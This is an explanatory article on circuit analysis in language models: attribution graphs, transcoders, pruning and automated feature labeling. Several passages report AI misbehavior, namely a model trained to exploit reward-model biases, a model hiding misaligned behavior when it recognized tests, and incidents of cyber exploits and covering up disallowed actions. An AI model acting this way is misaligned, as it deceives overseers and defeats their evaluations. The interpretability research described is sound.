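# Division of labor between automated tools and human analysts in circuit analysis

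## The steps of circuit analysis

Circuit analysis is a method for explaining a language model's output by tracing which internal parts of the model produced it and how those parts affected one another. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a circuit as a portion of the model's network of computations. Its nodes are internal parts of the model, and its edges are the flow of information between them.

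Software can calculate how strongly one part of a model affects another. Analysts, the human researchers who carry out or assess a circuit analysis, use judgment to decide what the parts mean, which of them belong together and whether the resulting explanation is true. For a long time only analysts did this work, but language models now do some of it too.

The field's standard example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might go from Dallas to Texas and then to the capital of Texas, as a person probably would, or it might have memorized the answer from similar sentences in training. Both would produce the same output, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found both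 at once, with one path through "Texas" and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint account by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, reports the same mixture on a similar prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a fairly weak open model from Google.

### Features and the replacement model

Most language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Its attention layers, each made up of several attention heads, move information from one token position to another. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position using large numbers of simple units called neurons. Both kinds of layer add their results to a running total that later layers take as input, so a researcher can split the model's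 computation into separate contributions.

Many neurons in a model respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore often use features, rather than neurons, as the units of a circuit. A feature is an internal unit that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept a person can name, such as the state of Texas or the word "digital".

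Features usually come from a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the model's MLP layers while using few features at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used a variant called the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Its largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

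Swapping the MLP layers for these features produces a replacement model, which analysts study in place of the original. For a small 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best replacement model and the original agreed on the most likely next token for only about half of a varied set of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they compute a version of the replacement model specific to that prompt. They add correction terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and they copy over the original model's attention patterns, which record how much each token position draws on every other. The outputs then match exactly on that prompt. The two models may still arrive at the output in different ways, so anything an analyst learns from the replacement model is a hypothesis about the original until someone tests it.

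The need for transcoders is less settled than it was in early 2025. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, a close relative of transcoders, and traces circuits on the neurons directly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire, and reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found transcoder features clearly easier to interpret than neurons, but they noted that an analyst can build the same kind of graph from neurons and keep the rest of the procedure. For the division of labor, the choice of unit matters mainly because it determines whether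 a transcoder has to be trained and how hard the units are to label.

### The attribution graph

An attribution graph is a map of the computation behind one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate output tokens and the error nodes, which represent the part of the computation that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another, and the edges leading into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so pruning removes the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behavior explained by about a fifth.

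The remaining graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so an analyst simplifies it further. The analyst first labels features with short descriptions of what they respond to or promote, then groups features that play the same role on the prompt into supernodes and treats each supernode as one unit. For instance, one Texas feature in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas. Its legal side is irrelevant to the capital, so the analyst can group it with the other Texas features in a "Texas" supernode. The finished diagram has a handful of boxes. "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both paths lead to "say Austin".

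An intervention is an experiment that changes an internal activation and measures the effect on later features or on the output. If the diagram is right, suppressing the "Dallas" features in the original model should weaken the "Texas" features, and Lindsey and colleagues found that it does.

Two gaps in these graphs limit every later step of the analysis, whether a human or an automated tool performs it. The first is that error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, where nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes and the model's refusal cannot be traced to its origin. The second is that attention patterns are fixed, so the graph includes the information that moved between positions but not why the model moved it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers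 a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph leads back to a feature that marks the correct option but does not show how the model recognized 1945 as correct.

### Circuits of features and circuits of components

An older line of work builds circuits from components, which are whole attention heads and MLP layers. A component circuit is meant to account for a capability across a dataset of similar prompts, and it succeeds if the selected components alone reproduce the model's performance. A feature circuit instead accounts for one answer to one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces, since a graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39 but does not directly give the general method for adding two numbers.

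*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers find component circuits. They pick a behavior, a dataset that brings it out and a metric, then decide how finely to divide the model. Next, they run a long series of patching experiments. In each one, they replace the activation of one part with its value from a different input, and keep the part only if the output gets worse. This process of finding which parts belong to a circuit is called localization. Researchers then explain what those parts do.

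Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with a fixed algorithm, ACDC. They tested it on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17, among other tasks. ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The algorithm was less reliable on some other tasks, and it returns only a list of connections, which researchers still had to interpret. Language models have since begun to do this interpretation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) take localization as given and have an AI system explain the components of circuits already in the literature.

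The history of feature circuits is almost the reverse. Localization was automatic from the beginning, because it is done by the calculation that builds an attribution graph. The texts on which a feature is active also give clues to its meaning, but there are many features to interpret. The six published component circuits that Haklay and colleagues use as test cases contain between 8 and 64 components each, whereas a pruned attribution graph for a single prompt often has hundreds of nodes. Labeling and grouping these nodes can take an analyst hours, and most of the recent automation of feature circuits addresses those two steps.

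### The steps, and four ways of doing them

Ameisen and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into four basic steps: decomposing it into parts, describing the parts, working out how they interact, and validating the descriptions. In practice, work on a feature circuit involves eight narrower steps, listed in the table below. The same list fits a component circuit fairly well, except that a dataset replaces the single prompt and patching replaces building and pruning the graph.

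There are four ways to get a step done.

- **By a fixed algorithm.** The computer follows a set calculation that involves no language model as a helper. ACDC and graph pruning are examples. People may still choose the settings.
- **By a language model inside a pipeline.** People fix the sequence of steps and write the instructions, and a language model fills in the content at certain points. In the pipeline of Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, the model GPT-5 mini describes each feature from example texts and then sorts the descriptions into supernodes. It has no say in what happens next.
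- **By an agent.** A language model chooses its own next steps, runs tools or code and reads the results. The agent of Haklay and colleagues, built on Claude Opus 4.1, proposes three to five hypotheses about a component, selects experiments, studies the outcome and goes round again until it settles on a description. It needed 4.5 rounds per component on average.
- **By an analyst.** A person does the step, usually with software for displaying the graph and running experiments.

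Real systems mix these. In the system Haklay and colleagues built, a researcher specifies the task and the circuit, an agent investigates each component, and a language model clusters the agent's descriptions without running further experiments. Calling a system "automated" therefore doesn't specify which steps are automated, or in which of the four ways.

The last column of the table describes the practice in the two circuit-tracing papers that Anthropic published in March 2025. Later comparisons use that practice as their starting point.

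| Step | Takes in | Gives out | Who or what did it in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a behavior and prompt | A question about the model | One prompt and the output token to explain | Analyst |
| 2. Build the graph | The prompt, the model and a trained transcoder | The full attribution graph | Fixed algorithm |
| 3. Prune the graph | The full graph and cutoff settings | A smaller graph of the most influential nodes and edges | Fixed algorithm, with settings from an analyst |
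| 4. Label features | Texts on which each feature is active, tokens it promotes, its neighbors in the graph | A short description of each feature | Analyst, sometimes starting from an automated label |
| 5. Group features | Labeled features and their edges | Supernodes and a simplified diagram | Analyst |
| 6. Form a hypothesis | The diagram and the graph behind it | A claim about the mechanism that predicts the effect of interventions | Analyst |
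| 7. Test the hypothesis | The predictions and the original model | Measured changes in features and output | Analyst, with software to run the interventions |
| 8. Check and report | The results of all earlier steps | A written account of the mechanism and its limits | Analyst |

### The March 2025 baseline

In these papers, automated tools did the calculations and people did nearly all the interpretation. People also made some of the choices behind the algorithmic steps. Ameisen and colleagues describe their pruning thresholds as arbitrary, a manual compromise between keeping the important paths and making the graph small enough to read. For the case studies, Lindsey and colleagues also tagged nodes of interest so that an extra round of pruning would not remove them.

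Ameisen and colleagues also tried to automate labeling and grouping. They sometimes used automatic feature labels as a first draft, but generally found human labels more reliable. For grouping, they experimented with clustering algorithms and concluded that none could produce the range of groupings their explanations required. They did not measure how coherent their own supernodes were, and left readers to judge that from the published graphs. Later studies that score automated groupings against human ones therefore rely on a baseline that nobody had checked systematically.

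The order of the steps was looser than the table suggests, since an analyst who has formed a few supernodes typically goes back and labels more features. But Lindsey and colleagues always fixed the labels and groups before measuring the results of the interventions, which kept them from redrawing a supernode to suit the outcome.

The researchers roughly estimated that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the case studies come from those successes. The baseline therefore describes how skilled people worked when the method succeeded, on a model they knew well and with an interface they had designed.

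In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library that let others repeat the procedure and generate graphs on several open models. It also announced a web interface, hosted by Neuronpedia, for annotating and sharing the graphs. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by the time Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote. Anthropic's own interpretability team has meanwhile changed its priorities to some extent. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a shift over the past year from the long-term aim of fully decomposing models towards research of more immediate use for safety.

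Much of the work on automating the human steps has come from outside that team, and it often reuses the Dallas prompt or questions like it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) uses the prompt to illustrate a pipeline in which a language model writes related prompts for probing the features. *ADAG* (2026), a pipeline for describing attribution graphs without human help, is tested on a set of these capital-city questions because analysts have already worked out the circuit by hand. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions of the same form, half about US states and half about countries. A known answer makes a system easy to score, but the intermediate step in these questions is a single named place that anyone can guess in advance. Few of the behaviors that analysts want to explain have such predictable intermediate steps.

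## Choosing a prompt, building the graph and pruning it

An attribution graph accounts for only one output token, so an analyst who wants to know how a model refuses requests, or whether it plans ahead, first has to find a prompt on which a single token captures the behavior. The algorithms that build and prune graphs will process any prompt, even one that yields a useless graph, so much depends on which prompt the analyst chooses.

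### Questions that suit an attribution graph

Many tokens are too predictable to be worth explaining, so when Ameisen and colleagues sampled ordinary text to evaluate their method, they used only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The wording of the prompt also matters. For the sum 36 + 59, they put "calc:" before the problem because their small research model did much better with it. To study acronyms, they made up an organization, the National Digital Analytics Group, whose abbreviation the model was very unlikely to have memorized.

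The same thinking applies to the choice of behavior. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, chose two-option multiple-choice questions to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku withholds information from a user who means harm. In these questions, a sentence announcing a harmful purpose often makes the model pick the wrong letter. The behavior is easy to trigger and measure, and it is clear whether it has occurred.

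Behaviors that span several sentences are harder to reduce to one token. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. When a user asks this model for top law schools, it lists five and then reminds the user to call 9-1-1 on witnessing a crime. The analysts built the graph for the first word after the list, where the model changes the subject, and traced it back to features representing the biases. In 50 samples continued from that point, 42% mentioned 9-1-1 and 56% urged the user to vote, so both biased endings were still likely. The choice of word mattered because a graph for a word in the middle of the reminder would probably have explained little more than how the sentence continued.

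Some questions are a poor fit however carefully the analyst picks the token. Ameisen and colleagues describe several kinds:

- **Copying.** Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" straight to the output. It doesn't show the interesting part, which is that the model looked for whatever had followed "Aunt" before.
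- **Things the model did not do.** The graph displays only active features. If the answer depends on a feature that stayed silent because others suppressed it, the graph omits it by default.
- **Unusual text.** A transcoder reproduces the model's computation badly on text unlike its training data, and error nodes take the place of features.
- **Long prompts.** Around a hundred features are active at each token position, so the graph grows quickly with the length of the prompt.

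The second kind has a partial remedy, a contrast prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features seem to be active by default, and features for familiar names or known answers suppress them. To explain why the model hallucinates, an analyst needs to know what kept the "can't answer" features inactive. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin", and concentrated on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. They could then add the inactive features to the graph. They expect such pairs to be important for many future analyses, but the method loses some of its openness because the analyst needs a hypothesis before choosing the pair.

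### Questions worth the effort

A question can suit the method but not be worth the time. The two largest industrial groups in the field have become stricter about judging which questions are worth it.

Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team is turning towards safety by favoring research likely to have an effect immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways of describing what goes on inside a model. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so anyone who relies on reading a model's outputs will miss more. Another reason is a series of incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Investigations of these incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or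 what in the context drove its decision.

In such cases the question comes from the incident, so the analyst has less freedom to look for a convenient prompt. Attribution graphs do worst on long, unusual prompts with no obvious single token to explain, and a transcript of a model misbehaving during a long task is likely to be that kind of prompt.

A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They now tie each project to a proxy task, an objective task that gives feedback on progress towards a real safety goal. They judge a proxy task by whether success on it would persuade them that they were closer to that goal. This approach came partly from their work on sparse autoencoders, on which they spent much of 2024. They measured progress mainly by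 how well a sparse set of features could reconstruct activations, but in hindsight they learned far more from trying the features on tasks, where several of their predictions failed.

Google DeepMind's researchers still allow projects driven by curiosity, but recommend a time limit and a proxy task as a final check. They also advise starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and adding complexity only when those fail. Circuit analysis would then come late in many projects, and their leading example didn't need it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's tests, largely because it recognized them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a single direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

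One commenter on the post argued that choosing questions this way steers researchers away from important discoveries, since nobody could have explained the impact of Newton's or Darwin's work in advance. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from modest steps of the kind the team proposes. The disagreement matters for attribution graphs because their designers, Lindsey and colleagues, value them mainly for exploration. They wanted a tool that makes few assumptions and can surprise its user, and a proxy task fixed in advance leaves less room for surprise.

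### Searching for questions automatically

If graphs are useful for exploration, a language model could do some of the exploring. Patel and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2-2B. They collected 1,000 Wikipedia snippets of one or two sentences and filtered out cases where the next word was a stop word (such as "the") or too predictable. Their pipeline labeled and grouped the features of each graph, and GPT-5.4 then rated how interesting each graph was, using criteria the researchers had written. The researchers used the ratings to narrow the 1,000 graphs to 10, read those, and found two interesting.

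One of the two came from the sentence "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continues with "Fork". Many features related to rivers were active, although the text never mentions water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have represented a river before naming one. The other concerned the Academy Award won by the film *La Maison en Petits Cubes*. The model answered "Animated", and the graph contained a separate group of features for each of several award categories, so the model may have been processing them in parallel.

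An analyst would probably not have written down either question beforehand, which favors the approach. The search also reduced the number of graphs people had to read from 1,000 to 10. Two of those ten were good, which shows how often the judge's selections deserved attention but is little evidence of how many good graphs it missed. Finding that out would require people to read a sample of the 990 it rejected.

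Among 1,000 graphs, a few may also look meaningful by chance, and a judge looking for interesting graphs will tend to pick those. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper reports that interpretability methods, even causal ones, can similarly yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Repeating the graph search with the feature descriptions shuffled would show how many graphs the judge finds interesting by chance. Patel and colleagues treat their graphs as sources of hypotheses, and the two finds are best read as hypotheses until someone tests them.

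For now, then, people still decided what to look for and what counted as a find. The judge did the sifting in between.

### How the software builds a graph

Once the analyst has chosen a prompt and a target token, the software runs the model and records which features are active, how strongly, and where each attention head looks. It then calculates an edge from every source node to every later node that the source can affect directly. For a source feature s and a target feature t, Ameisen and colleagues define the weight of the edge as

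A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the linear weight between the two features. Each feature writes one direction into the model's running total and reads another from it. The linear weight measures how well what the source writes matches what the target reads, summed over all the direct routes between them. Some routes stay at one token position, and others pass through attention heads that carry information to a later position. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 6 and its linear weight to a "Texas" feature is 1.5, the edge is 9. If the "Dallas" feature were half as active and nothing else changed, the edge would be 4.5.

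A language model is not linear, so this simple product is only possible because the software freezes the attention patterns and the scaling factors that keep the model's activations in range. With these frozen and transcoder features replacing the MLP layers, each feature's direct effect on the next is linear. A feature is active if the sum of its incoming edges exceeds its threshold.

For each target node, the software runs a backward pass, the same kind of calculation used in training, with gradients blocked at all the frozen parts. One pass gives the edges to the target from every earlier node. Each edge includes only direct influence. Influence that travels through another feature appears as a path of two or more edges, so an analyst can distinguish "Dallas" acting on "Austin" directly from "Dallas" acting through "Texas".

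### What frozen attention hides

Freezing attention leaves some influences out of the graph, even when the graph is otherwise successful. In the acronym example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output, but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects which tokens the model attends to, and the graph has no edges for that effect.

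In the copying example, the graph is missing the whole explanation because of the same gap. An analyst can still guess what happened, since researchers have understood this kind of copying for years. Multiple-choice questions are less familiar. For the question about the end of World War II, Ameisen and colleagues had to go beyond the graph, and found by hand three features that seem to mark a correct answer. Interventions showed that these features mattered, but the researchers describe much of the rest of their account as conjecture.

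Attention is harder to trace than the other edges because an attention score depends on two positions. The attending position supplies a query, and the position it might attend to supplies a key. The score is therefore attributed to pairs of features, one from each position, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

Goel and colleagues used such an analysis to study 129 questions, each paired with a statement of harmful intent. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers all of them correctly without the statement but only 48.1% with it. They traced the drop to an interaction in attention between harm-detecting features on the key side and refusal features on the query side, which together lower the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Even with a question this clean, a graph built with attention frozen would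 not have contained this interaction.

### How the software prunes a graph

The pruning algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output and discards the low scorers. It cannot simply rank nodes by their direct edges to the output, since a feature near the start of the computation may do all its work through others. The procedure of Ameisen and colleagues takes account of every path:

1. Replace each edge weight with its absolute value, so that suppressing counts as much as promoting.
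2. For each node, divide the incoming weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. For each path to the output, multiply the weights along it. A node's influence is the total over all its paths.
4. If the graph has several candidate output tokens, average the influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.
5. Rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until they hold a chosen share of the total. This share is the pruning threshold.

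Step 3 may involve an enormous number of paths, but a short formula covers them all. If A is now the table of normalized weights, then A² holds the strengths of all two-edge paths, A³ those of all three-edge paths, and so on. A computer can calculate the sum A + A² + A³ + … directly, because it equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. The algorithm also prunes edges, scoring each one by its normalized weight times the influence of the node it leads into.

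A toy version of the Dallas graph shows the arithmetic. It has four features and one output, "Austin", and leaves out input tokens and error nodes. The weights are invented, and each edge's normalized value is in parentheses.

| Feature | Edge into "Texas" | Edge into "Austin" | Influence on "Austin" | Running share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 9 (0.9) | 1 (0.1) | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 | 37% |
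| "Texas" | none | 5 (0.5) | 0.50 | 70% |
| "say a capital" | none | 3 (0.3) | 0.30 | 90% |
| "Fact" | 1 (0.1) | −1 (0.1) | 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 100% |

"Dallas" has one of the weakest direct edges to the output, but it ranks first in influence because it supplies nearly all the input to "Texas". With a threshold of 0.8, the algorithm keeps "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital", which together account for 90% of the influence, and drops "Fact", as an analyst would want.

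Stricter thresholds quickly remove nodes needed to explain the answer. At 0.4, "say a capital" disappears, and the graph no longer shows why the model named a capital rather than some other Texan city. At 0.3, "Texas" disappears too, leaving only a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin", and an analyst could easily conclude that the model had memorized the answer.

How to treat negative edges is also a choice. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative to taking their absolute values. In the toy graph, this would cut the influence of "Fact" from 0.15 to about 0.06.

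Some evidence suggests that the influence score picks out the right nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off individual features, influence predicted the effect on the output considerably better than direct edge weight or how active the feature was. But the score comes from the replacement model, so a feature that matters only through attention can rank low, and pruning can remove it before anyone has looked at it.

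### Where to set the threshold

The tenfold cut in nodes at the default settings reduces the behavior explained by about a fifth, as measured by a completeness score. This score is roughly the share of the input to influential nodes that comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one acronym prompt at four thresholds.

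| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Later cuts lose more completeness per node removed than earlier ones. Lowering the pruning threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 removes 181 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.17. Lowering it again to 0.7 removes only 28 more nodes and reduces completeness by a further 0.12. The default is a reasonable place to stop on this prompt, but it can't be shown to be correct from these figures alone.

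Thresholds also don't carry over between setups. In the experiments of Patel and colleagues, a threshold of 0.7 left about 585 nodes, compared with 27 in the example above, and they had to lower it to 0.4 to get graphs of about 40–80 nodes. Their model and prompts were different, which could contribute to the gap, but another likely cause is the type of transcoder. They used single-layer transcoders, in which a concept that the model keeps reinforcing appears as a new feature in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Their cross-layer transcoder collapsed it into features in the first layer. This makes the graph smaller but may hide a chain of steps that the original model really goes through.

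If a study reports only its threshold, readers can't tell much about how much of the graph was pruned. The number of nodes left and the completeness score are more informative, and software can calculate both.

The right threshold depends partly on whether a person or a language model will read the graph. A person can take in a few dozen nodes without much trouble. A language model can label several hundred, at a cost roughly proportional to their number, so automation makes looser thresholds more practical. Patel and colleagues used the 0.7 threshold to compare their groups with human ones, and the stricter 0.4 for the capital-city questions and the Wikipedia search.

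### Localizing a circuit of components

The analyst makes similar decisions for component circuits. Instead of a target token, the analyst chooses a metric, such as the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers. The analyst also chooses the contrasting inputs that supply the patched activations, and this choice affects the result. For example, if the two inputs differ only in a name, patching will mostly reveal the parts of the model that handle names.

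ACDC, the 2023 algorithm that tests connections by patching them one after another, is slow on large models. Later that year, Syed, Rager and Conmy proposed edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all connections at once. It runs the model on both inputs, takes the difference in each activation, and multiplies it by the metric's gradient, the rate at which the metric changes with that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass replace thousands of experiments. The estimate can be badly off where the model's response is far from linear. Later variants reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

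The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, gives researchers a common way to compare these methods across several tasks and models. One part of it measures how well the selected circuit reproduces the model's behavior at a range of circuit sizes, so that a method's score doesn't depend on a single cutoff. Attribution methods and methods that use optimization to learn which connections to keep did best on this part.

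Localization is thus nearly automated, in the sense that an analyst can choose a tested algorithm and run it. But the benchmark supplies the tasks, metrics and contrasting inputs, and it scores circuits of all sizes, so nobody has to pick one size. An analyst with a new question has to make all of these choices.

### How a bad choice shows itself

A graph dominated by error nodes is the easiest problem to spot, because the completeness score falls and the analyst can see this without reading any features. Ameisen and colleagues used their graph scores partly to flag prompts that the method handled poorly, and a pipeline could reject such prompts automatically. The analyst may be able to reword the prompt in more ordinary language, but this only helps if the odd wording was incidental. In the malware request written in scrambled capitals, the scrambling was part of what the analyst wanted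 to understand, so removing it would change the question.

When the problem lies in attention, the graph may instead be small and tidy, with strong edges from a word in the prompt to the same word in the output and little in between. A completeness score may not reveal this, because the features account for the information that moved but not for why it moved. An analyst who knows the method will recognize the pattern, but a pipeline that only labels and groups the nodes it receives would produce a neat diagram that omits the main step.

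A missing intermediate step is the most ambiguous sign. In the capital-city experiment of Patel and colleagues, the pipeline failed to produce a group for the state or country on 3 of 100 prompts, and people had to look at the graphs to find out why. In two cases, the pipeline had missed features that were in the graph. In the third, the pruned graph had no such features.

An absence like that has at least three possible causes. Pruning may have removed the features, which the analyst can check by rebuilding the graph with a looser threshold. The transcoder may never have learned a feature for the concept. Or the model may have reached its answer without the step. The last two are hard to tell apart, in larger models as well as small ones. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyme words in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the transcoder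 lacked the features or the model sometimes doesn't plan.

Finally, a complete graph can still include many features that don't help answer the analyst's question. On addition prompts, many features represent only that the text is mathematical or that a number should come next. Pruning keeps these features because they influence the output, and the model does need them, but they don't explain why it chose one number over another. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing a family of related prompts and setting aside the features they all share, which would automate part of the filtering. Someone would still have to choose the prompts, since that choice determines which features are set aside.

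## Labeling features

The nodes of a pruned graph are numbered features, and nobody can read the graph as an explanation until most of them have labels.

### How an analyst labels a feature

In the interface that Ameisen and colleagues built, an analyst who selects a feature sees excerpts from public datasets, highlighted to show how active the feature is on each token. Some excerpts come from the feature's strongest activations and others from weaker ones, down to zero. The weaker ones help because a feature that looks specific at full strength may respond to a wider range of text at half strength. The analyst also sees which output tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses. If the meaning is still unclear, the analyst can check which features feed into it and which it feeds into.

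An analyst needs more than one kind of evidence to label a feature. In the Dallas graph of Patel and colleagues, one feature promotes tokens such as "Washington", "Beijing" and "Canberra", and the next word in its excerpts is usually a place, so the right label is "say a capital city". The feature is active on words such as "in", "from" and "the", so an analyst who looked only at the highlighting might label it as grammatical. Analysts use "say" for features that push the model towards a word, to distinguish them from features that represent the thing itself. The distinction matters in this graph because a "Texas" feature helps the model reach "Austin", whereas a "say Texas" feature promotes a wrong answer.

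Ameisen and colleagues found two types of feature easiest to label. Input features, common in early layers, activate on particular tokens or closely related ones, so the excerpts are nearly enough to label them. Output features, common in late layers, promote particular tokens, and the list of those tokens is nearly enough to label them.

Features in the middle layers are more abstract. They may respond to a situation or topic that no single word expresses, and their promoted tokens tend to be less informative. *ADAG* traced which earlier tokens each neuron's activation depended on, for 128 random neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of the activation only in the first three layers, so in later layers an analyst who reads only the words near the highlighted token can easily miss what caused the activation.

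Even a sensible label usually covers more than the feature does. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, so each "say during" feature must represent something narrower than its label. They think their interpretations are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active. They still found a lot of structure using imperfect labels, perhaps because the choice of the next word rarely depends on these finer distinctions.

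A feature can also have an arbitrary gap in what it activates on. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to assess automated labels for features of Gemma-2-9b. One found a feature that activated on "station", "static" and "Stanford" but not on "state", which had a feature of its own. The researcher noticed the gap only after comparing the two features.

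### How automated labeling works

A transcoder with 30 million features has far too many for people to label. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced a method that uses language models both to write the labels and to score them:

1. Researchers run the model under study on many texts and record when a neuron or feature is active.
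2. A second language model, the explainer, reads some of these texts with the activations marked and writes a short description.
3. A third, the simulator, reads the description and a set of texts without activations. It predicts how active the feature will be on each token.
4. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This is the description's score.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true values, and a score near 0 means they are no help. The invented example below tests three labels for the Texas feature that responds to text about law and government.

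| Token | True activation | Predicted from "Texas" | Predicted from "Texas law and government" | Predicted from "law and government" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" in "the Texas Supreme Court" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "Texas" in "Texas state law" | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "Texas" in "Texas barbecue" | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| "Ohio" in "the Ohio Supreme Court" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| "river" in "along the river" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
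| **Score** | | **0.78** | **0.97** | **0.58** |

Only the barbecue and Ohio court rows separate the good label from the two broad ones. Without them, all three labels would make the same predictions and get the same score. A label's score therefore depends heavily on whether the test texts include near misses. Bills and colleagues had already noticed the problem of overly broad descriptions.

OpenAI's "Language models can explain neurons in language models" published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and reported that they were worse than descriptions written by people. Descriptions scored higher when more capable models wrote them, and when GPT-4 thought up possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

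*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) later introduced five scoring methods that need less compute than simulation. One, intervention scoring, rates a description by what happens when researchers change the feature, and it can explain features that the other methods miss. Kim and colleagues took three simpler scores from the same work. For the detection score, for instance, a language model reads the description and judges which of several texts activate the feature.

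Patel and colleagues use similar tests on labels written by GPT-5 mini. For each feature, the model reads five activating texts, the promoted and suppressed tokens, and the original prompt, then writes a label of 10–35 words. Given the evidence for one feature, a language model picked the right label out of ten 79.9% of the time, against 10% by chance. Given a label and ten texts, five of which belonged to the feature, it identified the right texts with 85.4% accuracy, against 50% by chance.

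### How far to trust the scores

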